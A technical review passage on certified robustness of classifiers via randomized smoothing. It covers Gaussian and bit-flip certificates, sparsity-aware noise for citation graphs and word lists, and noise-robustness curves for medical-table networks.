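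The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The chosen images are therefore all those on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ, which makes the worst base classifier linear. For the probability around x to be q, the plane must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(q) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attacker's image is closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so its noisy copies get label A with probability

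Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(q). With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16.

Ford and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest error with the same product of σ and a normal quantile. Here the product is a proven lower bound on that distance, but only for the smoothed classifier.

No larger radius can be guaranteed from q alone, because the base classifier might be the linear one in the proof. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii than necessary. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts that these proofs relied on differential privacy, a theory of how much an output reveals about one person's data, and Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions.

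With more than two labels, the probability q₂ of the runner-up can improve the radius to

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

If the top label has a probability of 40% and the runner-up 10%, this gives 0.51σ, even though q is below ½. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q₂ to 1 − q, which is easier to bound by sampling and leads back to the simpler formula.

Estimating q by sampling reduces the certified radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on q is 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.145 instead of the 1.163 that q = 0.99 would give. With the same proportion but only 1,000 copies, the radius drops to about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, so the method cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ.

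The formula does not include the number of features, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts the noise scale to a quarter, so a 224-by-224 image should tolerate roughly four times the σ that a 56-by-56 one does, and its certified radius can be four times as large. However, changing every pixel by a fixed amount also moves the larger image four times as far, so the protection against such a change is about the same.

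### One changed bit

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, apply the same argument to discrete features. Let x and x′ be bit strings that differ in one bit, and let the noise flip each bit with probability p = 0.1. The noise treats all the other bits of x and x′ identically, so only the differing bit affects the ratio of probabilities. There are two groups of noisy strings:

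| Differing bit in the noisy string | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has x's value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Has x′'s value | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

The worst base classifier again gives label A to the strings with the highest ratio first. If q is 0.9 or less, all the strings labeled A can come from the first group. In that case x′ gets label A at most 10% of the time, so there is no certificate.

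If q is 0.95, the first group supplies only 0.9. The remaining 0.05 has to come from the second group, where every unit of probability around x is worth nine around x′. The noisy copies of x′ therefore get label A with probability at least 0.1 + 9 × 0.05, or 55%, and the vote survives the change. The break-even point is where

0.1 + 9(q − 0.9) = 0.5,

which gives q = 0.944. At p = 0.3, the corresponding equation is 0.3 + (7/3)(q − 0.7) = 0.5, and q only has to exceed 0.786. For any p below ½, the condition for one changed bit is

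q > 1 − p/(2(1 − p)).

When the base classifier's label for x wins the vote, this limits the local rate to 5.6% at p = 0.1 and 21.4% at p = 0.3. A classifier that copies a single bit has q = 1 − p, so it always fails the test, which is the correct result.

If x and x′ differ in r bits, the noisy strings fall into r + 1 groups according to how many of those bits the noise flipped. Lee and colleagues divided the strings more finely, and for ImageNet-sized inputs their calculation took about four days for each noise level and each r, though it only has to be done once. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use only the r + 1 groups, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of features.

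A Gaussian certificate also works for binary features, since changing r bits coded as 0 and 1 moves the input a Euclidean distance of √r, but it is weaker than the bit-flip certificate. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.39, rounded to the nearest bit, is equivalent to bit flips with p = 0.1. At this noise level, certifying one changed bit requires q above 0.995 with the Gaussian formula and above 0.944 with the bit-flip formula. Lee and colleagues prove that the bit-flip certificate is always at least as strong when the classifier sees only rounded bits. The Gaussian proof must also cover base classifiers that use the information lost in rounding.

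### The price of more noise

Certifying several changed bits requires a very large majority at low flip probabilities. The argument above gives these thresholds for q:

| Changed bits | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99495 | 0.944 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.9938 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.9999995 | 0.9993 | 0.906 |
| Most bits certifiable if 100,000 votes all agree | 1 | 4 | 21 |

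We can infer much about the vote at one input from the vote at another only if their noisy copies have similar distributions. At p = 0.01, the bit where x and x′ differ almost always keeps its value, so their noisy copies hardly overlap. At p = 0.5, the noisy copies of every input would have the same distribution, so every input would get the same label.

The three-bit rule that is positive only when all three bits are 1 shows what happens in between. We can calculate q exactly for each input and look up the number of changed bits it certifies:

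| Input | Smoothed label, q and certified flips at p = 0.1 | Smoothed label, q and certified flips at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | negative, 0.999, 2 | negative, 0.973, 3 |
| 100 | negative, 0.991, 1 | negative, 0.937, 3 |
| 110 | negative, 0.919, 0 | negative, 0.853, 1 |
| 111 | positive, 0.729, 0 | negative, 0.657, 0 |

At p = 0.1, the smoothed classifier equals the original rule, and each certificate gives exactly the number of flips the input can withstand. At p = 0.3, the certificates are larger, but the smoothed classifier mislabels the input 111. The certificate at 000 proves that the smoothed classifier gives all eight inputs the same label, so it is more robust because it is constant.

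Gaussian noise has the same trade-off for a slightly different reason. If the base classifier is linear and the boundary is at distance 1, q is 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84.1% at σ = 1, but the certified radius is 1 in both cases because the larger σ exactly offsets the smaller majority. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in general, raising σ can weaken a certificate by lowering q. More noise helps when q stays high, or when the ceiling of 3.81σ limits the radius.

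Networks lose a substantial amount of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with different amounts of Gaussian noise and ran certification on 500 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Euclidean radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
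|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean images correctly. At radius 2.0, the certified accuracy was 19%. The paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice at this radius too, but this must be a slip, because 100,000 draws at that noise scale cannot certify a radius above 1.91.

These radii are small. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

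Some later methods reduce the trade-off by adding noise more selectively. For tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image, Schuchardt and colleagues add less noise to the parts of the input that matter most to each output. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a random subset of pixels or network nodes, which suits defence against attackers who can alter only some of them.

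### Certified accuracy since 2019

Lee and colleagues tested discrete changes on MNIST digits, with every pixel rounded to black or white, and on ImageNet photographs. For ImageNet, the noise replaces some colour values with other random values, and altering one colour value of one pixel counts as one change. The table compares networks trained and certified with each kind of noise.

| Changed features | MNIST, bit flips | MNIST, Gaussian | ImageNet, random replacement | ImageNet, Gaussian |
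|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 70.1% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 25.2% | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 9.7% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The discrete certificate is the better choice for this kind of change, but it is often pessimistic. Lee and colleagues tried every change of one or two pixels to the MNIST digits and found that the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%, not the certified 92.1% and 77.4%. The certificate is pessimistic because it has to hold for every base classifier with the same q, and most real networks are less fragile than the worst of these.

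Knowing the type of base classifier can close this gap. For decision trees that use each feature at most once, Lee and colleagues calculate the exact worst case. On molecules described by 1,024 binary features, with one bit changed, the exact worst-case probability of a label differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average.

For Euclidean distance, the biggest improvement came from removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary image classifier. Together they form the base classifier, which is highly accurate in noise, so q is high. Neither part needs retraining. The method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71%, 14 points above the previous record and 22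 above the 2019 figure.

Diffusion models still lead. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls them the state of the art and uses them in its own base classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method beats all others on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than those methods.

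*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers, including 81% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier Euclidean results, because the radius here is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The method also replaces sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation. Such a large improvement needs an independent check.

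*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends certification to inputs that combine text and an image. It combines the likelihood ratios for discrete and continuous noise into one certificate that covers attackers who can change both.

Computing time is still a problem. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the usual 50,000 test images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Its solution is to train a second network to predict the vote shares.

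*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that need no sampling, also objects that a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes many more draws. The first claim may be right for some uses, but the second seems overstated. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes in agreement and σ = 0.5, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million without extra draws shrinks the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135.

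### The guarantee covers the vote

All these certificates apply to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier can change its prediction after a much smaller change to the input. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also makes this point when comparing smoothing with a method that certifies the original network directly.

Suppose a base classifier on 100 bits gives label A to every string except one, which is x with its first bit flipped. At p = 0.05, noise turns x into that string with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.03%. The local rate is therefore tiny, and q is high enough to certify two flips. The certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, which returns A for every string, but an attacker can change the base classifier's prediction by flipping only the first bit.

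A small pocket of wrong labels next to x also barely affects the local rate under Gaussian noise, since almost no noisy copies land very close to x. An auditor can't rule out such a pocket from a noise rate above zero, however many draws they take.

However, for any base classifier, the local rate at one input limits the local rate at nearby inputs. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) study systems that add Gaussian noise and answer with the label of a single noisy copy. They prove that the probability of any label differs by at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 between two inputs at distance d. With d = σ = 0.5, this is 38 percentage points, so a label with probability 99% at x has probability at least 61% anywhere within 0.5 of x. The formula from the Gaussian certificate also uses the value of q, which raises the lower bound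 to 91%.

To benefit from a certificate, a system must take the vote every time it makes a prediction. Voting takes much less computation than certifying. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and labelled 65% correctly. The system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

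An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave label A with barely more than half of the vote. The smoothed classifier's true label is still A, as guaranteed, but a sample of 100 copies is too small to establish this, so the system abstains.

### A limit on every classifier of random bits

Certificates give a number of bit flips that cannot change a label. Diochnos and colleagues instead prove that a certain number of flips is enough to reach an error. For inputs of 10,000 random bits and an error rate of 1%, about 117 flips are enough for at least half of all inputs.

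The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how little a set of a given size can grow when it expands. Here, expanding a set of bit strings means adding every string within r flips of it. Among sets of the same size, the smallest growth occurs for a Hamming ball, which contains all strings up to some distance from a centre. If the centre is the all-zeros string, the ball contains every string with at most a certain number of ones.

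The number of ones in a random 10,000-bit string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. About 1% of strings have 4,884 ones or fewer. If a classifier errs on exactly these strings, an attacker can cause an error with at most 117 flips from any string with up to 5,001 ones, which is just over half of all strings. For any other set of errors covering 1% of strings, at least as many strings are within 117 flips of an error.

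For large n, increasing the share of strings from μ to μ′ takes about

√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

flips. Since this grows only with √n, the share of bits that an attacker has to change falls as inputs get longer. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 33 flips for 784 bits, or 4.2% of them, but only 0.12% of a million bits. Going all the way to 99% takes twice as many flips. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. With 10,000 bits and an error rate of one in a million, about 238 flips are enough for half of all strings.

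The inequality also limits certificates, because it applies to any set of strings, including all those with a particular label. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all 10,000-bit strings, then about 99% of strings are within 117 flips of a string with the first label, and the same is true of the second. A certificate for 117 flips is valid only if no string with the other label is that close, so at most about 2% of strings can have one, for any such classifier and any method of certification.

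The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier or the true rule. It does assume the following:

- Every bit string is equally likely.
- The attacker may flip any bits.
- The classifier makes some errors, and the attack succeeds when it reaches one of them.

The last condition matters in an experiment by Diochnos and colleagues. A standard learning algorithm had to find which of 100 bits must all be 1 for a positive label. When the true rule used 20 or more bits, the training data almost always contained no positive examples, so the algorithm required all 100 bits to be 1. Changing the prediction of such a classifier takes about 50 flips on average. But if the true rule uses 20 bits, about 10 flips are enough to cause an error, because they make the true label positive while the prediction stays negative.

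The theorem also shows only that suitable flips exist. An attacker still has to find them among the enormous number of ways to choose 117 bits out of 10,000.

Real data violate the uniformity assumption more than any other. Suppose the only inputs that occur are 100 strings of 10,000 bits, chosen at random, so that any two differ in about 5,000 bits. Suppose also that the true label and the prediction both stay the same within 2,000 flips of each string, and that the classifier is wrong about one string and right about the other 99. Its error rate is 1%, as before, but an attacker starting from any of those 99 needs more than 2,000 flips to reach an error.

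Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover the distributions behind images, voices or other data of practical interest. The result might carry over if a smooth generator could turn uniform random bits into realistic data, because an attacker could then flip the generator's input bits. Without such a generator, the bound does not apply to data such as the citation graph Cora-ML, which Bojchevski and colleagues use as an example. The graph has 2,810 papers and one bit for each possible link between them. A paper has about six links on average, whereas uniformly random bits would give it about 1,400.

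## Sparse binary data: citation graphs and word lists

Flipping 0s and 1s with the same probability suits data in which both values are common, but in a lot of binary data nearly every feature is 0. A word list has one feature for each word in a vocabulary, and most documents contain only a small fraction of those words. The citation graph Cora-ML from the previous section is sparse too, with about six links per paper out of a possible 2,809.

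If an input has 10,000 binary features, 50 of them 1, then flipping each feature with probability p = 0.01 turns, on average, about 100 of the 0s into 1s and 0.5 of the 1s into 0s. The noisy input has about 150 ones, two thirds of which were added by the noise.

The problem is worse for graphs. For Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of p = 0.01 adds about 28 random links per paper. To add only one per paper, p must be about 0.00036. Certifying robustness to a single changed bit then requires a vote share q above 0.9998. At that p, the noise also removes only about one real link in 2,800, so it hardly tests what happens when links are missing.

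### Separate probabilities for adding and deleting

Bojchevski and colleagues use what they call sparsity-aware noise, which flips each feature independently. A 0 becomes 1 with the addition probability p₊, and a 1 becomes 0 with the deletion probability p₋. With p₊ = 0.0005 and p₋ = 0.1, the input with 50 ones gains about five ones and loses about five.

Each paper in Cora-ML also has a word list, which contains about 51 of 2,879 possible words. In several experiments, Bojchevski and colleagues applied p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6 to these lists, which removes about 30 words from a paper and adds about 28. The list stays nearly the same length, but more than half of its words are now random.

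The classifiers were graph neural networks, which label a paper using its own word list and those of the papers linked to it. Bojchevski and colleagues trained them on noisy data. The smoothed classifier's accuracy varied by at most 2% across the noise levels they compared for word lists, and a little noise even improved it. They liken this to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Noise on the links harmed accuracy more than noise on the word lists.

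### Certifying additions and deletions

The certificate covers every input that an attacker can reach by adding at most r_a ones and deleting at most r_d. These two limits replace a single limit on Hamming distance. They are useful when one kind of change is easier than the other, as when a fraudster can create new links but cannot remove other people's.

The proof again considers the worst base classifier with vote share q, and compares each noisy string's probability starting from x with its probability starting from the attacked input x′. Each of the r_a + r_d changed features contributes one of two factors to this ratio:

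| Changed feature | Noise leaves x's value alone | Noise flips x's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in x, 1 in x′ | (1 − p₊)/p₋ | p₊/(1 − p₋) |
| 1 in x, 0 in x′ | (1 − p₋)/p₊ | p₋/(1 − p₊) |

In both rows, moving from the first factor to the second multiplies the ratio by

p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)).

As with equal flips, the ratio therefore depends only on how many of the changed features the noise flips, so the calculation still takes little compute. For ten additions and ten deletions, it needs only 21 groups of noisy strings.

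For example, let x contain a word that x′ lacks, with p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6. The word appears in 40% of the noisy copies of x and 1% of those of x′. If the worst base classifier gives label A to all strings with the word first, x′ gets label A with probability 0.01 + (0.99/0.6)(q − 0.4). This exceeds ½ when q is above 0.697. The same method gives the other thresholds for q:

| Changed features | Equal flips, p = 0.1 | Ones removed, p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6 | Ones added, same noise |
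|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.816 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.889 | 0.990 |

Removals are easier to certify than additions. The noise deletes each word 60% of the time, so the vote includes many copies without it. The noise adds any given missing word to only 1% of copies, so the vote contains little information about how adding it would change the classifier's output.

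### Results on graphs and images

Bojchevski and colleagues compared the methods on word lists, using a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network. For each paper, they found the largest number of changes that the certificate covers, then averaged these numbers across papers.

| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flips, p = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
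| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

They chose p = 0.1 for equal flips because higher values made accuracy unacceptably low. An older method, which shows the classifier only a random fifth of the features, certified 2.01 changes of either kind.

The sparsity-aware figures are much better but still small. The attacker may make all the allowed changes to one paper's word list or spread them over the whole collection. Ten deletions would remove a fifth of the words in a typical Cora-ML paper, but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 140,000 words in the collection.

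In the last row of the table, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than three additions. The noise in this row never adds 1s, so noisy copies of x′ can match those of x only if the noise deletes every 1 that the attacker added. For k additions, this has probability 0.8ᵏ, which falls below ½ at k = 4.

Links were harder to certify than words, and added links were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues explain that most papers have so few links that an attacker can outweigh them with a few false ones to papers in another class. When they set p₊ = 0 for links, the certificates for deletions improved considerably. They argue that this is useful even though attackers usually add links, because deleting the false links from an attacked graph recovers the clean one, and the certificate guarantees the same prediction for both.

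Graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, were the most robust to changed words, and APPNP, which spreads predictions along the links, was the most robust to changed links. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the networks is really robust, especially to changed links.

On black-and-white MNIST digits, flips with p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.2 certified clearly more images against deletions than equal flips at 0.2, and about as many against additions. This is slightly surprising, because the unequal flips need a higher q to certify one change of either kind (0.889 for a deletion and 0.938 for an addition, versus 0.875 for both under equal flips). The gain must come from the cleaner images, which make the network's votes more consistent.

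On ImageNet, they used the same noise as Lee and colleagues and certified the same accuracy, but cut the calculation time from four days to 2.5 milliseconds.

### What unequal noise gives up

The amount of sparsity-aware noise depends on the input. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, a paper with 20 words loses 12 on average and a paper with 100 loses 60, while both gain about 28. The average Hamming distance to a noisy copy is 41 for the first paper and 88 for the second. If the second paper has a higher local rate, this may be simply because it has more words.

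The noise also flips zeros and ones with different probabilities. When the two probabilities are equal, an input x is as likely to become y as y is to become x. The Fourier formula for the prediction-change rate relies on this symmetry and on the bits being uniformly random. When the probabilities differ, uniformly random bits are no longer uniform after the noise is applied.

A version of the formula does survive for independent features that are each 1 with probability

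p₊/(p₊ + p₋),

because the noise then creates as many ones as it destroys. The Fourier expansion has to use features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the bit correlation becomes 1 − p₊ − p₋, which reduces to 1 − 2p when the probabilities are equal. For p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the required share of ones is 1.6%, close to the 1.8% in Cora-ML's word lists. But the words in a document are far from independent, so the formula is at best a rough guide to the rate on real papers.

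Robustness to additions and robustness to deletions are now separate quantities. A guarantee against any r changes must cover every mix of the two, including all additions or all deletions, so it cannot exceed the smaller of the two figures. With p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 0.8, the figure is 18.66 for deletions but 2.14 for additions, which limits the overall guarantee to barely better than equal flipping.

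An auditor can also measure the prediction-change rate separately for additions, by setting p₋ = 0, and for deletions, by setting p₊ = 0. A single rate measured with both kinds of noise could hide the fact that a classifier's predictions stay the same when words are deleted but change when almost any word is added.

### Noise on a few papers at a time

An attacker on a social network or a citation site may control only a few accounts or papers but be able to change them completely. Scholten and colleagues designed hierarchical smoothing for this case. It selects each paper with probability s, then applies sparsity-aware flips only to the word lists of the selected papers. The classifier also receives an extra column that marks the selected papers.

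Suppose the attacker changes r papers. With probability Δ = 1 − sʳ, the noise misses at least one of them. The proof assumes the worst about these cases, namely that they all count towards label A at x and none do at x′. This leaves a vote share of

(q − Δ)/(1 − Δ)

among the cases where the noise covers every changed paper. An existing certificate turns this share into a lower bound for x′, and the prediction is safe if the bound times 1 − Δ is above ½.

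With s = 0.8 and q = 0.95, one changed paper gives Δ = 0.2 and the remaining vote share is 0.9375. At p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, this certifies three deleted words, while ordinary sparsity-aware noise certifies four at the same q. Hierarchical smoothing is therefore better only if leaving a fifth of the papers clean raises q or accuracy enough, or lets the classifier tolerate heavier noise on the selected papers.

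Scholten and colleagues tested hierarchical smoothing on Cora-ML against an attacker who deletes up to 40 words from one paper, which is most of a typical list. Adding noise to every paper kept accuracy high but certified few predictions, while hiding the complete word lists of random papers certified more predictions but lowered accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing offered better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than either method, with s = 0.81 among the good settings. Its advantage was greatest when the attacker controlled few papers but could change them a lot, and it disappears if the attacker can reach every paper. The number of changed papers, r, is also limited because sʳ must exceed ½, so at s = 0.8 no prediction can be certified against changes to more than three papers.

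Schuchardt and colleagues consider an attacker who must use a single altered graph to change the labels of many papers. Changes that affect one paper's label may do little to another's. The researchers add localized noise, which is weaker near the paper being classified, to give each prediction its own certificate for each part of the graph. An optimisation program then combines these certificates to bound how many labels any one set of changes can alter.

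### Later work on graphs and text

Certifying against many added links still requires a p₊ so high that the noisy graph is hard to classify. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AuditVotes* that accuracy drops below 50% at p₊ = 0.1, which adds about 280 random links to each paper in Cora-ML. Before classifying each noisy graph, they repair it by removing links between papers with dissimilar word lists and adding links between papers with similar ones. The certificate still applies because the repair step and the classifier together form a new base classifier.

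On Citeseer, a citation graph with six classes, the repair raised accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9% in a test with up to 20 inserted links. Before the repair, the classifier did worse than random guessing, so it is a weak baseline. The repair also relies on word lists, which the attacker in this test cannot change. A classifier that ignored the links would be unaffected by changes to them, so its accuracy would be a more informative baseline.

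Lai and colleagues also discard votes in which the classifier has low confidence, and with both steps they report a certified accuracy of 72.6%. They present a proof that the certificate holds for any such filter, but a counterexample contradicts it. Suppose the base classifier returns A if one particular bit is 0 and B if it is 1, and the noise flips each bit with probability 0.1. If the input has a 0 there, A gets 90% of the votes. Certifying one flip takes 94.4%, so the input is correctly left uncertified. Now suppose the filter discards two thirds of the votes for B, depending on the other bits. A's share of the remaining votes rises to 96%, which is enough to certify the input. But if an attacker flips the bit, 10% of the noisy copies give a vote for A and 30% give a vote for B that is counted, so B wins. A valid certificate would have to account for the discarded votes, and the 72.6%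 needs rechecking.

Sparsity also causes problems for certificates that don't use random flips. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who alter the training data. The standard defence divides the data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and has the classifiers vote, so that each altered label or link affects only one vote. With 80 parts, this reduced accuracy on Cora-ML from 79% to about 40%. With 281 parts, each has on average only four labelled papers to cover seven classes. If the links are divided instead, each part has almost none once there are more than 50 parts. Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps with predicted labels and links.

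The 2020 certificate is still in use. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to compare a standard graph convolutional network with a more robust design on the Cora citation graph. The more robust design had higher certified accuracy at every tested number of word changes.

Most of the computation in randomized smoothing goes into sampling. Bojchevski and colleagues, for example, used a million noisy copies of each graph. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) shows that a quantum computer could estimate the vote with quadratically fewer runs of the classifier, which might mean thousands instead of millions. The classifier would also have to run on the quantum computer, so this is a distant prospect for large networks.

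Recent methods for text work on the sequence of words instead of a list of 0s and 1s. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random elements of a sequence, at a rate that depends on the input. Neither needs a rate for switching on each of the thousands of words that a document doesn't contain, so both avoid the problem with equal flipping.

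## Medical tables with binary, categorical and continuous columns

A patient's record usually mixes yes/no answers, category codes, whole numbers and measurements. Neither bit flips nor Gaussian noise suits all of these, so anyone testing a classifier's robustness on such records has to choose a noise model for each kind of column or leave some columns unchanged.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to numeric columns and never change categorical ones. Their main tests use networks for heart disease diagnosis, breast cancer diagnosis and MNIST digit classification.

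### Noise scaled to each column

Levene and Harris multiply the noise scale σ by each column's own standard deviation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 18 mmHg and cholesterol one of 50 mg/dl, then σ = 0.1 gives noise scales of 1.8 mmHg and 5 mg/dl. A single σ therefore sets the noise for the whole table, and its effect doesn't depend on the columns' units.

However, scaling noise to a column's spread can misrepresent the size of its errors. A blood pressure cuff is as accurate in a varied group of patients as in a uniform one, but this rule adds more noise to the varied group's readings. A few very large values can also increase the noise added to all the others. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, therefore also try a version that adds less noise where a column's values lie close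 together. On a table of credit card customers, this cut their measure of instability to about 30% of its previous value for each of three models, without changing the models' order.

For whole-number columns, Levene and Harris round the noisy value, so noise smaller than 0.5 has no effect. In a column with a standard deviation of 1, the noise changes fewer than one value in a million at σ = 0.1, 4.6% of values at σ = 0.25 and 32% at σ = 0.5. A test at small σ hardly changes such a column. Prakash R and colleagues had the same problem and raised the noise scale for discrete columns.

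Levene and Harris also vary the probability p that a value receives noise, using 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This p is unrelated to the flip probability. When p is 0.25, the average variance of the noise is a quarter of what it is when p is 1. For a linear classifier with many small weights, this should have the same effect as adding noise to every value at half the σ.

### A bound on the error

The robustness measure in this work is a bound on the network's error. A network is θ-robust at noise scale σ if θ is the smallest number for which

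P(error on the noisy test set ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

Levene and Harris set α = 0.05, so θ is the 95th percentile of the error, and a lower θ means a more robust network. They approximate it by Monte Carlo sampling. By the definition, this means disturbing every record in the test set, calculating the error, repeating both steps many times with fresh noise, and taking the value that 95% of the errors do not exceed. The 95% refers to repetitions of the whole test, not to patients, so θ can be low even when the errors for a few patients are large.

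For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which compares the network's class probabilities with the true labels. With two classes, it is the average over patients of (1 − t)², where t is the probability the network gives to the true class. A perfect network scores 0, and one that always gives both classes 50% scores 0.25.

This is quite different from the prediction-change rate. Noise that lowers t from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the patient's contribution from 0.01 to 0.16 without changing the prediction, while noise that lowers t from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction but raises the contribution only from 0.24 to 0.26. Levene and Harris also define the mean squared difference between the network's outputs with and without noise, which needs no true labels and is closer to a prediction-change rate, but all their results use the first measure.

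### Robustness curves for three networks

A robustness curve shows θ divided by the error without noise, for σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Levene and Harris fit each curve with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

The curve rises from a lower limit d to an upper limit a. It is steepest at σ = c, and b controls its steepness. They also mark the "knee", the point of greatest curvature before the steepest part, where the slow initial rise ends.

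The table shows the results of applying noise to every numeric value. The last two rows come from setting σ = 1 in the fitted curves.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 28 | 30 | 784 |
| Accuracy without noise | 85.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Brier score without noise | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| σ at the knee | 0.16 | 0 | 0.19 |
| σ at which θ is twice the score without noise | above 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
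| θ at σ = 1, as a multiple of the score without noise | 1.9 | 5.2 | 29 |
| θ at σ = 1 | 0.205 | 0.105 | 0.403 |

Noise multiplies the heart-disease network's error by the smallest factor, always less than two, but that network starts with five times the error of the breast-cancer network. At σ = 1, the breast-cancer network's error is still only about as high as the heart-disease network's error without noise. In absolute terms, noise raises the heart-disease error slightly more, by 0.099 compared with 0.085. The MNIST network is nearly useless at this noise level, since giving all ten digits equal probability would produce an error of 0.45.

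Levene and Harris suggest using the knee as the limit of acceptable noise for classifiers. This works badly for the breast cancer data, where the knee is at zero even though the error doesn't double until σ = 0.30.

The Gompertz function fits every curve with an R² above 0.99. This is not strong evidence that it is the right formula, because a function with four adjustable parameters can fit many smooth rising curves. Reading the upper limit from the fit is also risky. For breast cancer, the fitted limit is 10.1 times the original error, almost double the highest value the curve reaches in the tested range.

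To rank datasets, Levene and Harris rescale all the curves to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the share of the σ range over which each curve lies below the others. This index ranks breast cancer above heart disease. The top rank goes to a small network that predicts the US cancer death rate from the calendar year, although its error doubles by σ = 0.055 and is about 94 times its original value at σ = 1. Rescaling removes the height of each curve, so the index measures when the error rises relative to its final level, not how much the noise increases the error.

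The results with partial noise are more informative. If only the variance of the noise matters, multiplying the σ at which the error doubles by the square root of the share of disturbed values should give the same number for every share.

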